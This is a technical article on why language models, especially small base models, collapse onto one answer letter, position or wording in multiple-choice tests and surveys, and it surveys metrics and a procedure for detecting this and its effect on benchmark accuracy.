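Census questions may exaggerate this lack of response. A question such as "What is this person's sex?" has no right answer when the prompt doesn't describe a person, so even a capable model has little information to base an answer on. The near-uniform averages don't imply that large base models would respond as weakly to exam questions.

Post-trained models varied more from question to question after averaging, but they remained closer to a uniform distribution than to that of the US population. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but it was nearer to the census figures than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

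Near-uniform answers can also lead to wrong conclusions about whose opinions a model represents. Studies of this question compare a model's answers with those of different demographic groups, and a near-uniform model will best match whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys as well. Earlier research had reported that base models most resemble people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups' answers are the closest to uniform within their categories of income, ideology and religion.

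### Testing the letter against the position

In the main census test, A was always the first option, so a bias toward A could include a preference for the first position. A further experiment on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and Llama models randomised the letters and positions independently. Letter bias and position bias were both statistically significant for most questions. Letter bias was more common, and the preference for A tended to exceed the preference for the first option, particularly in models below a few billion parameters. Position bias shrank more than letter bias as model size increased.

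The researchers suspected that small models favour A because it often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often. The small models then favoured I over A. This result supports the explanation more directly than the GPT-2 vectors that Li and Gao found.

Removing both letters did not solve the problem. With labels such as R, S, N and L, which have more similar frequencies, the letter bias became somewhat less common but the position bias grew substantially. In terms of the two-part score, if the strongest preference is removed while the content signal is still weak, the next strongest preference determines the answer.

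### Small open models in 2023

The census study reports probabilities, so it doesn't show how often models would pick each letter. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, counted the answers given by 26 open models with 1.3 to 7.1 billion parameters, chosen in late 2023. They asked, in five phrasings, whether each of 885 statements was true, ranging from facts to conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The options were always "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". "Yes" was the right answer for only about 5% of the statements.

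With the letter readout, 17 models answered A all or most of the time and two mostly answered D. The paper classes ten of the 26 as base models, but one of them, BLOOMZ, is a fine-tuned model. Six of the remaining nine collapsed:

| Usual answer with the letter readout | Base models |
|---|---|
| A | OpenLLaMA 3B, OpenLLaMA 7B, Falcon 7B, RedPajama 7B, Pythia 6.9B |
| D | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
| Varied | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B |

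When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, all six collapsed models kept choosing the same letter or position, regardless of the text now there. Four post-trained models instead collapsed onto a wording and kept answering "Yes".

The base models collapsed even though the prompt included eight solved examples that covered every answer letter. Five of the examples had the answer B, but no base model settled on B, so copying the most common answer can't explain the collapse. The last example's answer was D, so GPT-Neo's preference for D could be recency bias.

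In all six collapsed base models, the four letters together received almost no probability, so the recorded answer depended on tiny differences between very unlikely tokens. This is surprising because the prompt included eight examples that each ended in a letter. One possible cause is that the readout used the token for "A" without a preceding space, while the models gave more probability to the token with one. Falcon, RedPajama and Pythia also mostly answered A when they generated text freely, so the letter readout alone does not explain their collapse. In free text, GPT-Neo and OpenLLaMA 7B mostly failed to give a usable answer, and OpenLLaMA 3B often failed too.

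The paper's totals for successful models conflict. According to the abstract, four models properly select an answer and five "of these" ignore the order of the options, which is impossible. The introduction gives a total of two. In the detailed results, four models, all built on Mistral 7B, gave varied answers under both readouts. Five models were independent of option order under both, but two of them, Vicuna 7B and MPT-7B-Instruct, mostly answered "Yes". Only the base model Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version met every criterion, including a reasonable total probability on the letters. Mistral 7B is about the same size as Falcon 7B and Pythia 6.9B, so something other than size must explain the difference.

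### When the letters begin to work

The amount of training may be one factor in collapse. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten base models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their random initial parameters. The researchers saved each model at 21 points in training and tested it in two ways on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test.

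| MMLU format | Mean final accuracy | Typical spread between the ten models | Steadiness of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter readout | 25.9% | 0.57 points | 0.09 |
| Text readout | 37.5% | 0.22 points | 0.95 |

The spread is a standard deviation, averaged over the 21 points. Steadiness is a rank correlation between accuracy and training time, and equals 1 when accuracy rises at every step. The models' accuracy stayed close to chance throughout training with the letter readout but improved steadily with the text readout.

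Chance accuracy doesn't prove collapse, because random guessing gives the same score, and the paper does not report how often the models chose each letter. With letters, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.251, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. These models had learned some of the material, but their letter probabilities reflected almost none of it, so correcting for a preferred letter would have recovered very little.

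Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its MMLU accuracy with letters jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook its accuracy with the text readout. Large, fully trained models usually score higher with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with text. The researchers recommend the text readout for comparing training choices early on, when it gives a steadier signal. They found that the two scores correlate at 0.92 across 70 models.

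The jump doesn't mean that a model learns every kind of labelled question at once. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 checkpoints, 100 of them from its main pretraining stage. They asked for the same 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in several formats. For multiple choice, they numbered the options and rotated the correct one through every position, so a model that always chose the first option would score at chance. They considered a format to have emerged at the first checkpoint where the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts.

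| Format | Emergence |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 steps |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 steps |
| Choosing the right answer from four options | 99,000 steps |
| Choosing which of two options is *not* the answer | 868,000 steps |
| Judging a statement true or false | End of the final pretraining stage |

The model learned ordinary multiple choice soon after sentence completion, given that the checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart. It took almost nine times as long to learn the negated version as the ordinary one, although the negated version also only required choosing a numbered option. A base model that answers ordinary multiple-choice questions well may therefore still fail when questions have a less familiar form.

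### What practice with the format does

Models can also learn the format from training data that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They separated models trained before November 2023 from those trained after, because around then developers began to describe adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text, rewriting part of it as questions and answers, or choosing their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

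To compare models trained with different amounts of computation, the researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $C$ is training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy starts to rise with compute at the threshold $c_e$, at a rate of $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of the newer models at equal compute.

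On MMLU, the newer models' advantage was about 7 percentage points with letters but only 0.8 points with the text readout, which was not statistically significant. The two groups also did about equally well with the text readout on ARC-Challenge (a school science test) and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene), but the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points, respectively, when the tests used lettered questions. The newer models were better at the lettered format but did not evidently know more.

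The researchers then trained all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining. This reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU to half a point. Older models often rose from chance by ten points or more, while newer ones improved comparatively little. As a check, the researchers gave the practice to only some older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher than the same models without it. Recreating the gap this way supports a causal link between practice and the newer models' lead.

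Practice also lowered the size at which a model could use answer letters. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, it began to rise at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of Pythia 410M, which is about 23 times less compute. As few as 6,400 questions more than halved the threshold.

These results measure accuracy, not the share of answers that fall on one letter. But the census study found A-bias in the Pythia family, and Pythia 6.9B was among the models that answered A in Khatun and Brown's study. Practice probably ended collapse in at least some of these models, since a model that always gives the same letter can't score far above chance on a balanced test. The low thresholds also suggest that many small models have the capacity to link letters to answers but have seen too few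 examples of the format.

### Current small models

Accuracy gives an upper limit on how collapsed a model can be. If each of four letters is correct on a quarter of the questions, a model that gives its favourite letter on a share $f$ of them, with $f$ at least 0.25, can be right on at most 0.25 of all questions when it gives that letter and on $1-f$ when it doesn't. So

$$f \le 1.25 - \text{accuracy}$$

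An accuracy of 25% is compatible with complete collapse, while 73% means that no letter can have received more than 52% of the answers.

Two papers compare the formats in recent small models. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) tested post-trained Qwen3 models with the step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The table gives accuracy with no solved examples. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

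| Model | Kind | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, text | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base | 44.3% | 35.5% | 25.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Post-trained | 27.6% | 31.7% | 25.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Post-trained | 73.1% | 39.9% | 59.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Post-trained | 90.0% | 55.1% | 80.1% | 55.2% |

The Llama and Qwen rows come from different papers with different prompts, so comparing formats within a row is safer than comparing families. Within Qwen3, the ability to use letters appears between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Sood and Savelka raised the smallest model's accuracy with letters on HellaSwag from 25.6% to 78.5% by training it on questions from the same benchmark, so even that model can learn the format.

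The same base model can look collapsed on one test and not on another. With letters, Llama-3.2-1B scored 67.4% on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, so by the formula above it can't have chosen any one letter more than about 58% of the time. On HellaSwag it was at chance with letters, although the text readout showed that it often recognised the right continuation. The HellaSwag prompt contained a scene, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", but no question. This layout is probably rarer in training text than an exam question followed by "Answer:". Across all 22 models, which have up to 24 billion parameters, HellaSwag accuracy averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text.

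When Llama-3.2-1B answered by letter, its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 67.4% with no solved examples to 37.9% with ten, while its accuracy with the text readout rose from 55.0% to 70.0%. Lee and colleagues picked the examples at random, so an uneven mix of answer letters may have contributed to the fall.

Collapse on exam questions has probably become rarer in small base models since 2023. A base model with 1 billion parameters now scores well above chance when answering by letter, whereas several older ones with about 7 billion answered A to almost every question. But the evidence comes from few model families and leaves out Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3. Collapse also persists on other kinds of questions, such as the opinion surveys that Liu and colleagues gave to base models in 2026.

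### Whether this is a small-model problem

Size matters when training is similar, but large models can collapse too. The base models GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-30B gave constant answers on Song and colleagues' personality test. They collapsed onto a particular wording under a text readout, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that larger models use letters better. But it shows that 20 or 30 billion parameters are not enough to make a base model respond to the content of a questionnaire.

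Larger models can still have a milder position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MMLU varied strongly with the position of the correct answer when its reasoning mode was off. Giving the models five solved examples from a widely used training collection reduced the bias in most of them, but increased it in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B-MoE and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The examples had little effect on the frontier models DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all of them, though this requires the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

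A small model that hasn't collapsed can still favor options for reasons unrelated to the question. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened one option in each MMLU question without adding information about the answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B normally scored 60.3% when answering with letters, far too high for a collapsed model. Its accuracy rose to 89.0% when the correct option was lengthened and fell to 36.3% when a wrong one was lengthened. Lengthening a wrong option lowered the 72-billion-parameter version's accuracy much less, from 85.4% to 75.6%. The small model could connect letters to texts, but its preference for longer texts still led it to miss many questions it otherwise answered correctly.

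## How collapse is measured

Studies of collapse report several statistics, and a model that ignores every question can still score well on some of them. The answer counts from one compressed model illustrate the differences. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B, which they describe as a pretrained model, by storing each weight in its main layers as one of three values. The compressed model then answered the 14,042 questions of MMLU by letter, choosing A 13,852 times, B 113 times, C 14 times and D 63 times.

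### Counting the answers

The simplest measure is the share of answers that fall on the most frequent option, also called the modal share. If $n_i$ of $N$ answers fall on option $i$, it is

$$m = \frac{\max_i n_i}{N}$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and one that spreads its answers evenly over $k$ options scores $1/k$. The compressed Qwen model scores 0.986. The evaluator has to decide whether to count letters, positions or option texts. The three counts are the same on a questionnaire that always prints its scale in the same order.

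Unlike the modal share, normalised entropy takes into account how the remaining answers are distributed. The census study computed it from a model's probabilities, but the same formula works with the shares of recorded answers. If one of four options takes 95% of the answers and the other three share the rest equally, normalised entropy is about 0.18, close to the value of 0 for a constant answer. The compressed model has a normalised entropy of 0.06.

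The entropy of a model's answers can differ greatly from the entropy of its probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.13 to A, B, C and D on every question, the entropy of its probabilities is 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. But its recorded answer is always A, so the entropy of its answers is 0.

Entropy also falls only slightly when a model has a moderate preference for some letters. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. The base model Llama-30B answered A on 34.6% of them, B on 27.3%, C on 22.3% and D on 15.8%, which gives an entropy of 0.97. Yet on the full test, moving every correct answer to A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

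A model can have clearly higher entropy than another and still be less accurate. Before compression, the Qwen model answered D on 59% of the MMLU questions, with an entropy of 0.74, and got 44.7% right. After Malik and colleagues fine-tuned the compressed version, its answers were spread more evenly across the letters than the original's, with an entropy of 0.88, but its accuracy was 24.3%, no better than guessing.

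### Measures that need an answer key

If a test has correct answers, an evaluator can check whether success depends on where the correct answer stands. The unevenness figures that Zheng and colleagues reported do this. Their name for the measure is RStd, short for the standard deviation of recalls. With $r_i$ for the success rate (recall) on questions with correct letter $i$, and $\bar r$ for the average of these rates, it is

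$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1-\bar r)^2 + \dots + (r_k-\bar r)^2}{k}}$$

A model that always answers A has a recall of 1 for A and 0 for the other letters, so with $k$ options its RStd is $\sqrt{k-1}/k$. That is 0.433 with four options and 0.5 with two. With four options, a model that got every question right when the answer was A or B, and every other question wrong, would score higher, at 0.5. Some papers divide RStd by the average recall and call the result RSD, which is 1.73 for a model that always gives the same answer to four-option questions.

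Zheng and colleagues preferred recalls to simple counts because counts depend on the answer key. If D is correct more often than A, an unbiased model should answer D more often. RStd still assumes that correct answers are placed at random, and Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found an exception. In their sample of MMLU questions, 41 had a correct answer like "all of the above", and 37 of those answers were option D. Hanna and Feng had the post-trained model GPT-4.1 mini rate each option separately, so that position could not matter. Its accuracy on questions with correct answer D was 77.4%, and 82.6% without the "all of the above" questions, so part of the unevenness came from the questions rather than from a preference for a letter.

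A model with a low RStd can also give unstable answers. When Hanna and Feng prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, its errors no longer favoured particular letters, and its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Reordering the options still changed its answer on 53.3% of questions, compared with 54.7% without the reasoning step.

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, proposed a measure that compares the model's answers with the key directly. Their Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence, or CKLD, is

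$$\text{CKLD} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is letter $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's answers on that letter. It is 0 when the two distributions match. For a fully collapsed model it is infinite, because $q_i$ is 0 for letters the model never gives. With an evenly spread key, the 95% example scores 1.70 in natural logarithms and the compressed Qwen model about 2.9.

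CKLD depends heavily on the letters the model picks least often. If the 5% of answers outside A all fell on B, CKLD would rise from 1.70 to infinity, even though A's share had not changed. Adding a small constant to each count avoids infinities, but the score then depends on the size of the constant.

Choi and colleagues argue that RStd and RSD fail when the answer key is uneven. They simulated a model that gets half the questions right and guesses on the rest, with A correct on 55% of the questions. They expected a good measure of bias to be lowest when 55% of the guesses were also A, but neither RStd nor RSD was, and RSD was lowest when the guesses were evenly spread. This is a weakness only if matching the key counts as being unbiased. A model that has learned that A is usually right and ignores the question would get a perfect CKLD. RSD's behaviour seems better for detecting answers that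 ignore the question.

The next table gives all four measures for a test with four options and an evenly spread key, leaving aside chance variation.

| Behaviour | Modal share of letters | Normalised entropy | RStd | CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.433 | Infinite |
| A 95% of the time, other letters equally often, ignoring the question | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.404 | 1.70 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
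| Always correct | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Random guessing and perfect knowledge give identical values, so none of these measures can replace accuracy. RStd and CKLD also can't be computed for opinion surveys and personality tests, which have no correct answers.

### Asking each question in several orders

Reordering the answer options can measure collapse without an answer key. Studies usually rotate the options, so the texts appear in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then 4, 1, 2, 3, and so on, until each text has appeared once in every position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen text changes between these orders. A-bias, the measure in the census study, also relies on reordering, but it averages the probability of a single letter.

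*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a post-trained model with 3.8 billion parameters. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right when "heat" was at A and wrong in the other three. In those three, "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability on the letters, so the content did affect the model's output, but the preference for A was slightly stronger.

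A single rotated question can reveal a flip, but to describe a whole test, Ok and colleagues pool the answers from all questions and all rotations and compute the share $f(r)$ that falls on each letter $r$. The standard deviation of these shares, the pooled SD, is a common kind of bias score. They prove that it equals the product of two simpler quantities.

The proof starts with a question that doesn't flip. The model picks the same text in all $k$ rotations, and that text visits every letter once, so the question contributes a share of exactly $1/k$ to each letter. Any unevenness must come from the questions that do flip. Let $F$ be the flip rate and $g(r)$ the share of the flipping questions' answers that falls on letter $r$. Averaging over both groups gives

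$$f(r) = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{k} + F\,g(r)$$

and subtracting $1/k$ from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{k} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Every letter's deviation from an even share is therefore $F$ times its deviation among the flipping questions. The same must hold for the standard deviations:

$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

$\text{SD}(g)$ is the positional skew. The result follows from arithmetic and holds for any model, as long as every text appears in every position equally often. With four randomly chosen orders, the product typically differs from the pooled SD by 16% to 18%. Under the same rotations, RStd similarly splits into the flip rate and the unevenness across letters of accuracy on the questions that flip.

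Three kinds of model with four options show how the two factors work.

A model that always answers A picks a different text in every rotation, so its flip rate is 1. All its answers fall on A, so $g$ is 1 for A and 0 for the rest, and the skew is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-0.25)^2 + 3\,(0-0.25)^2}{4}} = 0.433$$

A model that guesses independently each time picks the same text in all four rotations with probability $4 \times (1/4)^4 = 1/64$. Its flip rate is $63/64$, or 0.984, almost the same as the flip rate of the model that always answers A. But its answers spread evenly over the letters, so the skew is close to 0. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would produce a skew of about 0.007.

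A model that always picks the same option text, such as "Very Accurate", has a flip rate of 0 and a pooled SD of 0. Its skew is undefined because there are no flipping questions to compute it from.

| Behaviour | Flip rate | Positional skew | Pooled SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Independent random guessing | 0.984 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Always the same option text | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
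| Always correct | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

A pooled SD of 0.045 could come from a flip rate of 0.90 and a skew of 0.05, or from a flip rate of 0.15 and a skew of 0.30. Ok and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and the base model Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same pooled SD, although one had a high flip rate and a low skew and the other had the reverse.

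Some studies save computation by comparing only the original order with its reverse. This detects a model that always answers A, but with an odd number of options the middle one doesn't move. A model that always answers C on a five-step agreement scale picks "Neither" in both orders and appears stable, although rotating the options would reveal that it always answers C.

### What the two factors capture in practice

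Ok and colleagues used the letter readout to compute both factors for 41 models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. Thirteen of the models were base models, the smallest of which had 0.5 billion parameters. They computed the main correlations across base and post-trained models together.

Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The skew was much less closely related to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.33. Part of the flip rate's correlation is unavoidable, because a question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its $k$ rotations. At an accuracy of $A$, the flip rate therefore can't exceed $k(1-A)$. For example, with four options and 90% accuracy, at most 40% of the questions can flip. But the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option results with an accuracy of 75% or less,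 where this limit has no effect.

Flips also occurred mainly where the model's two leading options were close in probability. When a flipping question was compared with a stable one, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. To interpret the skew, the researchers estimated each model's letter preference from 5% of the questions and compared it with the flipping answers on the rest. On four-option tests the two matched well, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the similarity was −0.10.

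A high flip rate suggests that the content signal in the two-part score is often too weak to decide the answer, and the skew reflects the preference that decides it instead. Rotation alone doesn't show whether that preference is for the letter or the position.

Reporting only the pooled SD can mislead readers about what post-training does. Ok and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of the comparisons, or 16% counting only changes too large to be sampling noise. Post-trained models usually flipped less, but their remaining flips could be more lopsided.

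Testing only the four rotations of the options misses some instability. For models that the researchers ran on all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the rotations. Random variation between runs, by contrast, inflates the flip rate. The closed model gpt-6-luna changed its answer on 16.8% of questions when the researchers repeated the same prompt and on 21.0% when they reordered the options, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order may have been noise. Picking the most probable letter avoids this problem because the same prompt then gives the same answer.

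### Detecting collapse onto a wording

The flip rate is 0 both for a model that always chooses "Very Accurate" and for one that answers every item correctly, so it cannot distinguish them. PPA, the shuffling score of Robinson and colleagues, has the same limitation. To detect this kind of collapse, the evaluator has to vary the statement instead of the options.

Pairs of opposed statements are a simple way to do so. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, uses a balanced agreement index. With answers rescaled so that 0 is full disagreement and 1 is full agreement, it is

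$$B = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{forward}} + \bar{x}_{\text{reverse}}}{2}$$

where the two means are the average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before any reversal for scoring. A model that always chooses "Very Accurate" gets 1. A respondent who agrees with "You love to daydream" and disagrees with "You dislike changes" gets about 0.5.

A model that always chooses the midpoint also gets 0.5, so the index should be read together with the difference $\bar{x}_{\text{forward}} - \bar{x}_{\text{reverse}}$. That difference is 0 for every constant answer, but it is also near 0 for a respondent with a middling level of the trait, so it helps to test several traits. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses the same contrast between forward and reverse items to separate traits from response bias.

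*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) recommends a related check, in which the model also receives a negated version of each question. A small base model that fails this check may be ignoring the statement, or it may be missing only the "not". OLMo-3-7B learned to handle negated multiple-choice questions almost nine times as far into training as ordinary ones. Opposed statements without a negation, such as "You love parties" and "You prefer to be alone", avoid this ambiguity.

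A content-free prompt tests the preference directly. If a model gives the same answer, with nearly the same probabilities, whether the statement is present or blank, the statement has little influence. The result can depend on what replaces the statement. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, tried several content-free prompts on two post-trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters, using ten answer letters. Both models always chose I when the prompt contained only the answer format, and always chose E when asked for a random letter. When given a nonsense question with real options, they spread their answers almost evenly. An evaluator should therefore try more than one filler and keep the rest of the prompt the same as in the real test.

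The answer format can also affect the result. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, gave a post-trained model a featureless image instead of a tissue image. When they asked for its three most likely classes, it returned a normal-looking ranking. When they asked for probabilities for all nine classes and told it not to comment or choose an answer, it refused every time.

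The most general measure is the mutual information between item and answer, which is the amount that knowing the item reduces uncertainty about the answer. If $p_q$ is the model's probability distribution over the options for item $q$, and $h$ is entropy in bits without normalisation, it is

$$I = h\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_q p_q\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_q h(p_q)$$

The first term measures the overall variety of answers, and the second measures the variety that remains once the item is known. If the model assigns the same answer probabilities to every item, the two terms are equal and $I$ is 0, however flat or peaked the distribution is. A model that answers a balanced four-option test correctly and with certainty reaches the maximum of 2 bits.

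Mutual information can detect a signal that doesn't show in the recorded answers. In the earlier worked example, with a preference of 1.2 for A and a content signal of 0.8, the model answered A every time, so the entropy of its answers was 0, but its mutual information was about 0.09 bits. Detecting the signal this way requires the model's probabilities. If the evaluator uses picked answers instead, every $h(p_q)$ is 0, and $I$ equals the entropy of the answers.

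A positive value doesn't prove that a model understands the items, because the model could be reacting to their length or to a single word. A value of 0 can also occur without collapse if every item should get the same answer.

### When one answer is the right one

Any measure based on how often a model gives each answer can make an accurate model look collapsed. If a test listed every correct answer first, a perfect model would answer A on every question, so it would have a modal share of 1 and an entropy of 0, the same as a model that had collapsed onto A. Rotating the options would distinguish the two, because only the collapsed model would keep answering A after the correct answers moved.

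Rotation doesn't help with questionnaires. If 18 of 20 statements describe ordinary courtesy, such as thanking people for their help, a considerate person would sensibly choose "Accurate" at least 90% of the time. The same happens with factual surveys, as in the census question about giving birth. A high share for one answer is evidence of collapse only if the items should have produced different answers. Opposed statements guarantee this, because nobody can sensibly agree fully with both "You love parties" and "You prefer to be alone".

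### Thresholds for "degenerate"

No cut-off is generally accepted. Cacioli set the clearest one before collecting the data. Under this rule, a set of answers fails if its normalised entropy is below 0.90 and its modal share is above 0.40. The rule was meant for ten options, where an even spread puts 10% on each letter. It is too strict for four options: the uncompressed Qwen model, with an entropy of 0.74 and a modal share of 0.59, would fail despite getting 44.7% of the MMLU questions right.

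The rule was also a poor guide to whether Cacioli's own models were using the questions. He ran them under six instructions, most of which asked for poor performance, and checked whether they still did worse on harder questions. For each model, the rule and this check agreed in only three of the six conditions. In some conditions, the models chose a single letter for 50% to 72% of their answers, yet their accuracy still depended on question difficulty.

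*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) avoids a threshold by calling an option degenerate only if its value is exactly the same for every simulated respondent. Whether an option meets this criterion depends on how the researchers read the models' answers. When the models answered directly, no respondent ever chose the option in 85 of the 206 combinations of option and model. There were no such cases when the researchers used probabilities, which are rarely exactly 0.

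Malik and colleagues count a model as having shown some ability only if its accuracy beats both guessing and the best-scoring constant answer by at least two standard errors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall for each answer option, must beat guessing by the same margin. A collapsed model fails because its balanced accuracy is always $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. A model that guesses at random fails too, so failing does not show that a model has collapsed.

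In the opinion-survey results of Liu and colleagues, at least 94.9% of the answers were the first option, which would count as collapse under any sensible cut-off. If one option gets between about 50% and 90% of the answers, only further tests can show whether the questions still affect the model's choices.

### A test sequence

An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities could proceed as follows.

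1. **Check the readout.** Save the probability of every option for every question, along with the total that falls on the options. Add the probabilities of "A" with and without a space in front. A tiny total may mean that the readout is looking for the wrong tokens.
2. **Count the answers.** Compute the modal share and normalised entropy, once by letter and once by option text. Compare them with the answer key or, if there is none, with the answers that the items should invite.
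3. **Rotate the options.** Move every text through every position and compute the flip rate and positional skew. With four options, a flip rate near 1 and a skew near 0.43 indicate collapse onto a letter or position. A flip rate near 1 and a skew near 0 indicate something close to guessing.
4. **Separate letter from position.** If the answers follow one or the other, scramble the labels so that A is no longer always first, and see which the model follows.
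5. **Vary the statements.** If the flip rate is near 0 and the same text keeps winning, add opposed statements. Agreement with both sides, or the same midpoint answer to both, indicates collapse onto a wording.
6. **Blank out the content.** Replace the question or statement with two or three different fillers and compare the probabilities with those for real items.
7. **Look for a remaining signal.** Compute the mutual information from the saved probabilities. For questionnaires, first average each text's probability over the rotations, so that a preference for a letter cancels out. For exams, also compare accuracy under the letter and text readouts. If the mutual information is close to 0 and both readouts score at chance, there is probably little for a correction to recover.

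## What a repeated answer does to accuracy and safety-test scores

A model that gives the same letter to every question still gets an accuracy score. If the letter is A, the model is right whenever A is correct and wrong otherwise, so its accuracy equals the share of questions whose correct answer is A. The same reasoning covers a model that varies its letters but ignores the questions. If it gives letter $i$ on a share $f_i$ of the questions, and letter $i$ is correct on a share $q_i$, its expected accuracy is

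$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_i f_i\, q_i$$

A model whose answers don't depend on the question has an expected accuracy of $1/k$ if each of the $k$ letters is correct equally often, whatever mix of letters it gives. When the answer key is uneven, the score depends on which letter the model prefers.

### Different scores from models that ignore the questions

MMLU's correct answers are unevenly spread across the four letters. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that, averaged over the benchmark's 57 subjects, the correct answer is A for 23.1% of questions, B for 24.5%, C for 25.4% and D for 27.0%. A model that always answers D therefore scores 3.9 percentage points more than one that always answers A, though neither uses the questions.

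The usual standard error of an accuracy near 25% on MMLU's 14,042 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{14042}} \approx 0.0037$$

or 0.37 points, so the gap is about ten times as large. A direct comparison of two models on the same questions has a larger standard error, about 0.6 points here, and the gap is still more than six times that. A significance test would correctly find that the scores differ, but the difference comes from the answer key. A developer who used it to choose between two training datasets would pick the one that happened to produce a preference for D.

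The key also varies between subjects, which can give a collapsed model apparent strengths and weaknesses. The shares that Zheng and colleagues list for MMLU's four subject groups translate directly into scores:

| Subject group | Always A | Always D |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 21.4% | 28.9% |
| Social science | 21.7% | 31.1% |
| Humanities | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Other | 23.8% | 25.0% |
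| All questions | 22.9% | 26.9% |

The model that always answers D seems to know some social science and no humanities.

Real models score very close to these figures. The base model GPT-2 scored 23.1% in the test by Moore and colleagues, exactly the share of questions whose correct answer was A. Malik and colleagues' compressed Qwen model, which nearly always answered A, scored 22.97%. A score slightly below 25% looks like poor guessing, so it does not suggest that the model has collapsed into repeating one answer.

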